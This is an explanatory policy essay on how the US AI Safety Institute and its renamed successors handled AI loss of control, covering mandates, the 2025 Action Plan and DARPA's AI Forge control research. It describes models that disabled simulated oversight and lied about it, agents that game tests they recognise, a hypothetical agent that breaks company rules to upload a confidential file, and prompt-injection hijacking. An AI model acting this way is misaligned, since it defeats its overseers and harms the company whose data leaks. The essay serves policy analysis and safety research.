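# Loss of control in the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

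## What loss of control means, and how the US institute treated it before June 2025

The US government tests advanced AI models through an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The office opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's list of the office's publications. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff test models from American and foreign companies, publish some of the results and write guidance for developers.

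When the White House started this work in 2023, it listed evasion of human control among the dangers of powerful models. The June 2025 statement instead directed the office towards "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. It is hard to tell whether the earlier concern survived, partly because policy writers use "loss of control" to mean several different things.

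### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The second condition excludes cases where a system does something nobody wanted and an engineer then switches it off.

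Loss of control differs from misuse, where the danger comes from a person, such as a criminal who has a model write scam emails and gets what he asked for. It also differs from ordinary malfunction, such as when a model cites a court case that does not exist or gets a sum wrong. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control. A system needs capabilities that could undermine human control, such as concealing its behaviour or resisting shutdown. It needs a propensity to use them that way. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing or permission to run code.

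These categories can overlap. A person could deliberately instruct a system to escape control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that a plain malfunction could also cause a loss of control if it struck a capable system with wide enough access.

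They also found that nobody agrees on how bad things must get before the term applies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, speaks of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It does not require that the loss be permanent. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes much wider and includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. On that wording, loss of control happens all the time. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead:

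- "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, and falls below the level of economic damage at which the US government counts something as a national-level event.
- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

Experts disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed only early signs of the relevant capabilities. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli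 and colleagues (2026) used stronger language in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, calling control-undermining behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice and an early warning of loss of control.

### One leaked file, two causes

Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) access to its files and email, and asks it to compare prices from several suppliers. An attacker has hidden an instruction on one supplier's web page for any agent that reads it to email the company's confidential price list to an outside address. The agent reads the page and sends the list.

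In a version without the attacker, the agent finds an outside analysis service that would finish the comparison quickly but needs the full price list. Company rules forbid sending that file out, but the agent uploads it anyway and gets the comparison done.

The same file has left the company in both stories, and a log of outgoing traffic might look much the same. But the attack is agent hijacking, in which an outsider's hidden instructions make the agent act against its user. The upload is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Filtering out hostile text would have prevented the hijacking but not the upload, which involved no hostile text.

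The difference also matters for testing. To test for hijacking, as the center later did, an evaluator plants instructions and counts how often the agent follows them. An agent could ignore every planted instruction and still upload the price list when that was convenient for its own task. So a good score on a hijacking test is evidence that the agent resists attackers, but very little evidence about misalignment.

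Neither story is yet a loss of control, because the company can cut off the agent's access in the morning. Either would become one if the agent had also disabled the monitoring, or copied itself somewhere the company could not reach, and nobody could stop it. Misalignment matters here because a system that keeps working towards an unintended goal may also work around the people trying to correct it, whereas an ordinary error gives it no reason to.

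Misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A model may also draw the wrong lesson from good training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.

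Four more terms recur in the policy documents, and each bears on the leaked file in its own way.

An evaluation is a systematic test of a model's capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after release. Misalignment is difficult to evaluate because models now often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

Robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended under unusual or hostile inputs. The hijacked agent lacked it.

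Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. If it succeeded, engineers might find the tendency behind the upload before any file went missing.

In AI research, control means measures intended to keep a system safe even if it is misaligned, such as a monitor that blocks an upload regardless of the agent's reasons for it. In policy texts the word often means only the ability to direct a system, so a document can contain repeated promises of control without addressing misalignment. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" is also used in government to mean unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity, or an adversary taking over a weapon in defence.

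### A measurement agency takes on AI safety

NIST has no power to forbid anything. *U.S. Standards System*, a guide to how American standards work, describes it as a non-regulatory agency, founded in 1901, that serves as the national measurement institute. Its best-known document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance for organisations. Under the same limits, AISI could test a model and advise its developer but could not block a release.

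The institute grew out of an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) mentions the evasion of control in defining a new category, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of what such a model might do: help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

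Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, read all three as potential national security risks in a commentary that CNAS (2023) published three days later. On that reading, a national-security mandate could include loss of control.

The order required NIST to write guidelines for safe development, set out procedures for red-teaming (organised attempts to find a system's flaws) and create benchmarks for harmful capabilities "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". It did not explicitly require NIST to measure evasion of control, but the red-teaming guidance was to cover dual-use foundation models especially, and the order's definition of those models mentioned evasion of control.

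AISI needed the companies' cooperation to test models before release. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up AISI's access to its major new models before and after release, and joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. AISI also planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements, in collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute (later renamed the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI).

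NIST published reports on two joint US-UK tests, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November 2024 and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* in December. The table gives the US institute's own findings.

| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges; best comparison model 35% | Solved 45% of 40 public challenges; best comparison model 35% |
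| Biology | Similar to comparison models, mostly well below human experts; better with software tools | Similar to the best comparison models; better with software tools |
| Software and AI development | Average score of 57% at improving other models, where 100% is the best human result; best comparison model 48% | Average score of 48% on the same scale; best comparison model 49% |
| Safeguards against misuse | Public jailbreaks got past them in most cases | Not a domain of the test |
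| Misalignment | Not a domain of the test | Not a domain of the test |

For many of these tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent. Their software sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in a sealed-off virtual environment and sent back the result. This repeated until the agent finished or ran out of steps. This setup could in principle show an agent breaking a rule to get its answer, but the headline scores measure success at the task.

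The tests were still relevant to loss of control. Skill at hacking could help a system resist shutdown, and Bengio and colleagues note that automated AI research could bring loss of control closer. In terms of their three conditions, AISI measured some of the capabilities but not the propensity. The misuse framing is clearest in biology, where the stated worry was how people might misuse the model, and in the work on safeguards, where testers posed as users with malicious requests.

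In the full technical report on the Claude test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said their work covered "a narrow set of domains" and warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. Two tests in the institute's first working year are weak evidence of what it would have done later, but they do show that its published testing already left out misalignment before the institute was renamed.

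### The first months of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, including the definition that named evasion of human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148.

Fortune (2025) pointed out in February that AISI still existed after the revocation, but also relayed reports by Axios and Bloomberg that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. AISI looked especially exposed because, as GZERO Media's *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI* explained, it was so new that cuts to probationary staff could hit it hard.

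AISI also had a consortium of outside partners, which started in 2024 with about 200 members. It gave companies, universities and other organisations a say in how to measure AI safety, according to FedScoop. A press report in March 2025 said that NIST was removing the words "AI safety" from its agreements with such partners. That report remains unconfirmed, and even if it is right, a change of wording in a partnership agreement is weak evidence about what the institute's own staff were testing.

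### How to tell whether a concern survives

An agency can drop a concern without announcing it, or keep working on it under another name. Four questions help distinguish the two cases.

1. Does the mandate name it? Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the June renaming, argued that how people describe an institution reflects how they understand its purpose. Staff who want time and money for a problem are better off if they can point to a line in their instructions. But the 2023 order named evasion of control, and the two joint tests had no domain for it.
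2. Does the agency test for it? For misalignment, that means watching what a model does when its own task gives it a reason to break a rule. Measuring its skill at hacking, or its resistance to an attacker's tricks, answers something else.
3. Does anyone fund the research? Evaluators can take a set of hacking challenges off the shelf. Reliable tests for misalignment are still in development, as are interpretability and control methods, so an agency that wants them has to do the research or get someone else to do it.
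4. Does the agency act when it occurs? NIST cannot punish a developer. Its staff can still investigate an incident, publish what they find and change what they advise companies to do.

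## The June 2025 mandate and what it left out

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed AISI's purpose with a press statement of about a page. He could do this because Congress had never written that purpose into law.

The new name seems to have been a late choice. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration meant to keep "safety" in the name. A source who had seen an early draft of the press release told Axios that the office would have largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, the name no longer included "safety", and the final press release used the word only in the name of the old institute. At a gala that evening, Lutnick described the center as a place where people would go voluntarily for analysis and standards, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick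 Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

### The six duties

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the center six jobs:

1. With the rest of NIST, it writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry develop voluntary standards.
2. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. Here it is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
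3. It assesses what American and adversary systems can do, how far people are adopting foreign systems, and how the international competition stands.
4. It examines adversaries' systems for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".
5. It develops and runs evaluations with other parts of the government, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.
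6. It represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and works for American dominance of international AI standards.

Neither loss of control nor misalignment appears anywhere in the statement. The word "control" does not occur in any sense.

Some of the duties could still bear on loss of control. Security guidelines would help with an agent that an attacker hijacks, but probably not with one that uploads a confidential file because doing so is convenient. Work with the intelligence agencies could add those agencies' own concerns. The duty on foreign regulation might even work against efforts to address loss of control. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described this duty as new, since the old institute had worked with allied countries on a level playing field for companies. The European Union's Code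 of Practice names loss of control, and if the administration decided that the code was burdensome, the center would have to argue against it.

### An older list with one more item

In October 2024 a White House national security memorandum gave AISI much the same role. It made the institute the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers and put Commerce in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release. The risks to assess were "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate".

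Lutnick's three examples are the first three items of that list, in the same order. He left out "system autonomy" and the explicit permission to add other risks. The memorandum also told AISI to test at least two advanced models within 180 days and to find out, among other things, whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". Nothing in the June statement corresponds to that.

The significance of this omission is easy to overstate. A system can work autonomously for days and remain entirely under its owner's control. Neither of AISI's two published tests of late 2024 had a domain for autonomous malicious behaviour, so the institute had done little in public with the instruction before Lutnick left it out. But a staff member who wanted to run such a test in 2024 could have cited a line in a presidential document, whereas under the new statement they would have to argue that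 the words "such as" leave room for it.

### Two readings of "demonstrable"

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". The Commerce Department's press office did not immediately answer when CIO Dive, a trade publication, asked how the center differed from the old institute.

On a narrow reading, a risk is demonstrable only if it has already caused harm. That would exclude loss of control, which had not happened by June 2025.

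The best evidence that someone in the administration thought this way comes from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. On 24 July 2025, the day after the release of the AI Action Plan, he told a technology trade group that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for testing model safety, FedScoop reported. He said "we kind of lost our way" with "x-risk evals", meaning tests for threats to humanity's existence. He wanted NIST to return to standards and measurement science, after which industry could run whatever evaluations it liked. But Kratsios did not run Commerce, and he wanted to go further than Lutnick, whose June statement had kept the evaluations.

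The narrow reading also fits the statement badly. Two of Lutnick's three examples are biosecurity and chemical weapons, and AISI's biology tests dealt with what a model might one day help someone do. If the center had to wait for harm to occur, it would have had to stop that work. The duty also refers to capabilities that "may pose risks".

The list omits harms that have already happened. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, complained that the new priorities drew research away from bias and discrimination, which she counts among the best-documented harms of AI. Commerce evidently picked its examples for their bearing on national security, and whether the harm had already occurred seems to have mattered little.

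A more natural meaning is that an evaluator can show the risk to someone else. If a model solves a hacking challenge, the evaluator has a record of the commands it ran, and another evaluator can repeat the test.

The phrase "such as" supports the wide reading because it introduces examples and leaves the list open. Even if Lutnick's list were closed, staff could study misaligned hacking under its first item, because a model that breaks into a server is a cyber risk whether it does so on a criminal's instructions or as a shortcut to finish its task.

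The wide reading seems to fit the wording, but it only permits the center to test for loss of control and does not require it to. The agent that uploaded the price list needed no hacking skill, since it already had access to the file. A model that quietly does poor work on safety research, or behaves well only when it detects a test, does not fit under cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical weapons. A small office with many models to test will probably start with the risks its instructions name.

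The word "capabilities", which the statement uses for what the center evaluates in American models, may be a bigger obstacle than "demonstrable". Capability is only one of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control. Testers can learn a lot about the risk of biological weapons from capability alone, because a person supplies the bad intention, but loss of control also depends on the model's own propensity to cause harm. Even if the center measured every American model's hacking skill perfectly, it would not know whether any model would use that skill against the people running it.

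### What would count as a demonstration

A real demonstration of full loss of control would come too late to be useful. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) call loss of control a "hypothetical state". To get around the problem, they propose monitoring it with "indications and warning", a method from intelligence work in which analysts look for observable signs that a threat is developing.

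In the think tank's interview *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"*, the team said it wanted to observe what was happening instead of "dancing around hypotheticals". Tkeshelashvili said that early signs of the risk were already visible, though nobody knew how they would develop. This approach suits a mandate about demonstrable risks because people can look for each sign separately, long before the worst case.

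Some of those signs will appear first in a laboratory. Rejecting them for that reason would be inconsistent, because testers already use questions and simulated tasks to infer whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. An experiment in which a model disables simulated oversight is the same general kind of evidence.

A sceptic can fairly object to particular experiments, though. In those that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers had told the models to reach a goal "at all costs", so a model that switched off its monitor may just have been following a badly worded order. The result shows that the model can switch off its monitor, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do under ordinary instructions.

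A better experiment could use the price-list agent. Researchers would forbid it to send files outside the company, give it access to the convenient analysis service, and ask for an ordinary price comparison. They would run this several hundred times with different wordings and count the uploads. They would also need to vary the setting, in case the agent recognised the test and changed its behaviour. If a second team got similar numbers, the misalignment would be about as demonstrable as a score on a set of hacking challenges.

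It would still be a long way from loss of control, because an engineer could cut off the agent in the morning. To get closer, the researchers would have to give the agent a monitor it could disable and see whether it did so without being told to. They would then have to argue that people could not have stopped it outside the test environment, which no safe experiment can settle. Researchers can demonstrate the components of loss of control in a laboratory, but they can only infer from them that the complete event could happen, much as they can only infer from a model's answers about laboratory work that a biological attack could follow.

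### Hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems

Lutnick came closest to mentioning misalignment in the duty on adversaries' systems, which refers to backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone bypass a system's protections or trigger behaviour that its users do not expect. The quoted phrase could also cover a model that deceives its users, but it applies only to adversaries' systems, and the statement does not use the word "behavior" anywhere else.

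The threshold for examining adversaries' systems is also lower. The center's national-security evaluations focus on "demonstrable" risks, but "potential" vulnerabilities and the "possibility" of a backdoor are reason enough to examine an adversary's system. The difference may be an oversight by Commerce, since press statements get less scrutiny than statutes. It is also reasonable to be more suspicious of a model from a hostile country, because that country's government may have wanted something put into it. But an American developer can also produce a misaligned model by accident, through a badly chosen reward.

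The statement does cover American systems in a general sentence near the top, where Commerce promises to identify "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". A model that deceives its own developer could reasonably count as such a threat, which makes this the most useful line in the text for anyone who wanted the center to test American models for misalignment. But it appears in the introduction, where Lutnick explains the purpose of the change, and none of the six duties repeats it.

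NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the mission page on the center's own website, also lacks the general sentence about threats, and it omits Lutnick's remarks about censorship. The page as it stood on 24 November 2026, after the second renaming, has the six duties almost word for word, but it changes "AI" to "SI", for super intelligence, and replaces mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". It keeps "demonstrable risks" with the same three examples, and it still mentions covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries. Although its new name refers to superintelligence, the office had no more explicit instruction to study loss of control than it had in June 2025.

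The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft dated 22 June 2026, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Like Lutnick's statement, the draft lists cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but omits loss of control. It would have the center assess any "potential security vulnerability, flaw, or malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems, wherever their developers are, and it does not use the word "demonstrable". A tendency to deceive is easier to describe as a flaw than as a cyber capability. The draft also includes interpretability and robustness among the subjects for voluntary standards, so it would give staff more grounds for working on loss of control than Lutnick's statement does.

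### Continuity or a change of priorities

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, saw the center as the old institute under a new name. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the nonprofit's president, Brad Carson, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" because the center would still evaluate models, look for security vulnerabilities and examine risks from both domestic and foreign systems. He worried about whether Congress would give it enough money and authority.

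Industry groups were also pleased. The Information Technology Industry Council told CIO Dive that continued voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security, and it too asked for resources. The Business Software Alliance said it looked forward to sharing its work on good practice with the center.

Paulo Carvao, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, was fairly favourable at first. The day after the announcement, he wrote in *From safety to secure innovation* that the center retained some of the institute's core objectives and was well placed to develop standards with industry. But he distinguished security, which concerns technical and operational matters, from safety, which can extend to AI's effects on society, and he doubted whether security would be enough.

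A month later he was much more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. They granted that a security approach is measurable, but called it "potentially narrow". They argued that a commitment to safety would also mean accounting for long-term risks and ensuring that new models do not lead to catastrophic threats.

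Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. They argue that the center appeared to be aligning itself with companies such as OpenAI, and cite OpenAI's request in March for a single "front door" to the federal government. But the 2024 memorandum had already made AISI the government's primary point of contact for AI developers, so that part of the request matched the old institute's role. They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the coming AI Action Plan and found that about 94% of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI or safety. Those comments predate the renaming, and the categories are too broad to show much about support for work on loss of control.

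Carson and Carvao mostly disagree about what the institute's core was. Carson was right if it was testing models for dangerous capabilities, and later reporting supports him. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) found that the center had continued to test models, although people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with the center's work who said the same. It also reported that Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety. Carvao has the better case if the core was a commitment to long-term risk, because the June statement contains no such commitment.

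Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, already thought the old institute was too narrow. At NIST's first workshop for it, in November 2023, she asked for every working group to address bias and other public concerns. Instead, she recalls, the proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security. She thought the 2025 change went further in the same direction, and she expected the center to serve industry at the expense of academics and civil society.

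Kratsios was the most prominent critic of the old institute to welcome its replacement. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that he celebrated the move before a House subcommittee that January. IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role* (2026) reported that he supported the center's mission at the same hearing but did not endorse Representative Jay Obernolte's plan to put it into law.

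Carvao and his co-authors had asked for long-term safety research to be preserved, which neither continued testing nor a new statute would necessarily do. Lutnick's statement mentions research once, as work with industry on "harnessing and securing" the potential of commercial AI.

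## The July 2025 AI Action Plan's call for research and what came of it

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan". Most of it concerns deregulation, data centres, exports and competition with China, but one short passage calls for research on interpretability, control and robustness. Preventing loss of control would need progress on those subjects, and Lutnick had not mentioned them.

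### What the White House asked for

In the text preserved in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House began the passage by acknowledging that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", where "frontier" means the most advanced. Engineers know in general how a language model works, but they often cannot explain why it produced a specific output, so they struggle to predict how it will behave.

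The reason for wanting to fix this was mainly military. An unpredictable system is hard to use in defence, national security or any other work where lives are at stake. If researchers made fundamental breakthroughs, the United States could use AI "to their fullest potential" in those fields. Three recommendations followed:

1. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, should launch a technology programme with the center and the National Science Foundation (NSF) on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness".
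2. The government should give the same subjects priority in its next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research.
3. The center, several other agencies and academic partners should organise a hackathon, in which talented people from American universities would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

The first and third recommendations gave the center a role in research outside the six duties Lutnick had set for it, although DARPA would lead the main programme.

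A separate passage covers evaluations, which the White House described as the way the industry assesses performance and reliability. The White House wanted NIST and the center to publish guidance so that federal agencies could test systems for their own purposes, and the center to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Over time, regulators might use evaluations when applying existing law. The passage mentions no particular danger, and "reliability" would cover both whether an agent breaks its instructions and whether a benefits office's chatbot fills in forms correctly.

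In a third passage, on national-security risks in frontier models, the White House named cyberattacks, the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and "novel security vulnerabilities". It put the center in charge of testing for these risks, together with developers and agencies with expertise in those weapons and in cybersecurity.

This list is a little longer than Lutnick's, and the standard of evidence is looser. The passage does not use the word "demonstrable", and it covers risks that the most powerful systems "may pose" in the near future. That wording could include loss of control, which is a future risk. But the examples are still weapons and hacking, and the passage mentions "malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems, as in June.

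The plan also calls for NIST and the center to help add AI to the standards and methods of teams that respond to cyber incidents. The White House wanted those teams to be ready in case AI systems fail, but it did not discuss what might cause such failures.

None of these passages mentions loss of control, misalignment or deception by a model. The plan applies the word "alignment" to AI models only once, to describe Chinese models' agreement with Communist Party talking points.

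### What "control" meant

The White House did not define "control". The word could have meant containing a misaligned system, as it does among AI safety researchers, or only giving military operators a tool that does what they expect.

To make the price-list agent predictable, researchers would study which tasks and wordings lead it to upload the confidential file, so that the company could anticipate the problem. To contain the agent, they would build a barrier that blocks the upload even when the agent attempts it. Containment is harder in one respect, because a misaligned agent may look for a way around the barrier.

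The passage is worded from the operator's perspective, with unpredictability as the problem and wider use as the benefit. In the hackathon recommendation, "use control" sounds more like deciding who may use a system and for what than like restraining the system itself. The passage does not mention misalignment, and readers can follow it without knowing the concept.

Congressional staff came closer to the safety researcher's meaning of AI control. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a House Science Committee hearing that January, they explained it briefly, in brackets, as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control". They did not say what might take that control away, and the question stayed open until DARPA had to design research projects on AI control.

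### How outside readers received it

People who work on AI risk had expected a much worse plan. The newsletter Transformer titled its article *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising". The call for interpretability and control research was among the parts that drew the most praise.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI reacted similarly in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), putting the national-security evaluations first and the discussion of interpretability and control second. He expected each of the three research recommendations to help with the security of frontier AI, but added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

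One of the critics' two main complaints was that the White House had avoided the subject of loss of control. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss it explicitly.

Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gave a reason the omission might matter. They argued that by focusing on a race with China, the White House had downplayed the danger of a "possible shared competitor", meaning powerful AI systems operating outside any human's control. The United States and China might need to agree on common limits, such as continuing to build models that reason in human language, which people can read and check.

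The disagreement is about strategy as well as wording. If the main danger is that China gets ahead, moving faster makes the United States safer. But a system that nobody controls would threaten both countries, and moving faster could bring it closer. Guest and O'Brien's argument is compatible with support for the research programme. O'Brien welcomed it and hoped it would also take on neglected subjects, such as how several AI agents interact.

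The other complaint was about scale, and it came most strongly from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-free-market think tank. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) cited research in which language models had deceived and schemed, and judged the recommendations "modest given the potential risks". AEI considered the partnership between DARPA, the center and NSF a start, but wanted a dedicated national effort. It also found that about a third of the plan's recommended actions had no lead agency, that there was no timetable, and that it was unclear whether there would be new money.

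Some supporters read more into the text than it contains. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes a call for "major investment" in this research as "at the heart" of the plan. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* web page lists the research as one of 15 topics under the first of three pillars, and the plan does not specify a funding amount. Transformer thought the whole thing could plausibly end up as little more than lip service.

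AEI's complaint seems the more serious of the two, because researchers need a grant to study why agents break rules, but the grant doesn't have to mention loss of control. Jenny Marron of IAPS saw early on that the security research might be passed over. The three executive orders the White House issued alongside the plan all dealt with promoting and speeding up American AI. Agencies whose budgets and staff had just shrunk would have to choose between tasks, and none of the orders required them to choose the security research.

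### AI Forge

DARPA carried out the first recommendation, though it took most of a year. It held a workshop in January 2026 and announced the AI Forge programme on 1 June. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA and NSF developed the programme jointly, "working in close collaboration" with the center. University teams would do the research, and AI companies would help with models and computing power.

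The workshop brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA used their discussions to draw up 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. It published them in a report also titled *AI Forge* (2026), which it plans to update every six months.

The report defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". That could still be the operator's predictable tool. But the five challenges under that heading go a good deal further:

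- **Steerability.** Many AI failures are "failures of intent", in which a model pursues the wrong goal. DARPA wants models that recognise when they are uncertain and stop to ask a person if the stakes are high.
- **Provenance.** AI agents now write code and produce training data for other AI systems, so a flaw in one can spread to the next. Operators need a reliable record of what is running, which parts people wrote, and what has changed since the last version.
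- **Sandboxing.** A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. DARPA wants researchers to design it on the assumption that the agent inside may not be trustworthy.
- **Intervention.** When an agent departs from its operator's intent, software should correct it at once, for example by overriding its instructions, adjusting the model's internal activity or taking away its tools.
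- **Predictive evaluation.** Since capable agents can game a test that they recognise, DARPA wants tests that change the agent's surroundings without warning, look for "deception and goal drift", and estimate the risk of failures that are rare but catastrophic.

The sandboxing challenge shows that "control" came to include containing misaligned AI agents. DARPA lists "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent" as one reason to distrust the agent. It gives the example of an AI system that does scientific research and "exhibits rogue behavior", which the sandbox must keep from causing physical or digital harm.

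DARPA based the challenges partly on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. This is some evidence that they had more in mind than they wrote in the passage, or at least that they did not object to DARPA's broad reading of it. DARPA also hoped to lay the groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". That wording does not include the phrase "loss of control", but it is much closer to the concern than anything in Lutnick's statement.

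The interpretability challenges would also help with this problem. Many current methods show only that some feature of a model correlated with a decision. DARPA wants methods that establish which internal mechanism caused the decision, so that an operator can predict what the mechanism will do under stress. For agents, it wants tools that trace a whole sequence of actions and, when a monitor detects a problem, suggest explanations that researchers can test, such as that a particular stage of training produced the behaviour. DARPA also warns against automated explanations that are fluent but false, since an operator who believes them will trust the system too much.

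The five robustness challenges are mostly about attackers. They cover hidden backdoors in training data, AI systems that probe a defence thousands of times a second, groups of agents in which an attacker has taken over one member, systems that keep learning while in use, and ways to measure all of this. A project in this area could make agents much harder to hijack without addressing misalignment.

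The military purpose may also weaken the control research. DARPA repeatedly asks for protection that does not reduce a system's performance on its mission. It notes that checking every action beforehand could be far too slow, and suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions, with later or statistical checks on the rest. That is a sensible compromise for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, but it is less reassuring for one that is working around its overseers, because such an agent could do harm through many small steps that each look unimportant.

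### Who takes part, and what has started

DARPA issued *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, with the announcement and closed it on 22 June. It received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* programme page. The call also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, in a post titled *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition. Universities submit short proposals, a governing council chooses some of them for a "Pitch Day", and the winners get 12 months to do the work. According to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the forum's website, each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with separate groups working on interpretability and on sandboxing has to pick between them.

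Only American universities and military academies may apply. National laboratories cannot take part, but companies and other outside partners can join a university's team if Riverside approves. The rules don't guarantee a project in each area, so the council could in principle fund several good proposals on data poisoning and none on misaligned agents.

The rules call for winning teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so if a university builds a good sandbox for untrustworthy agents, an AI company or another government could adopt it. Unselected teams can try again in later cycles.

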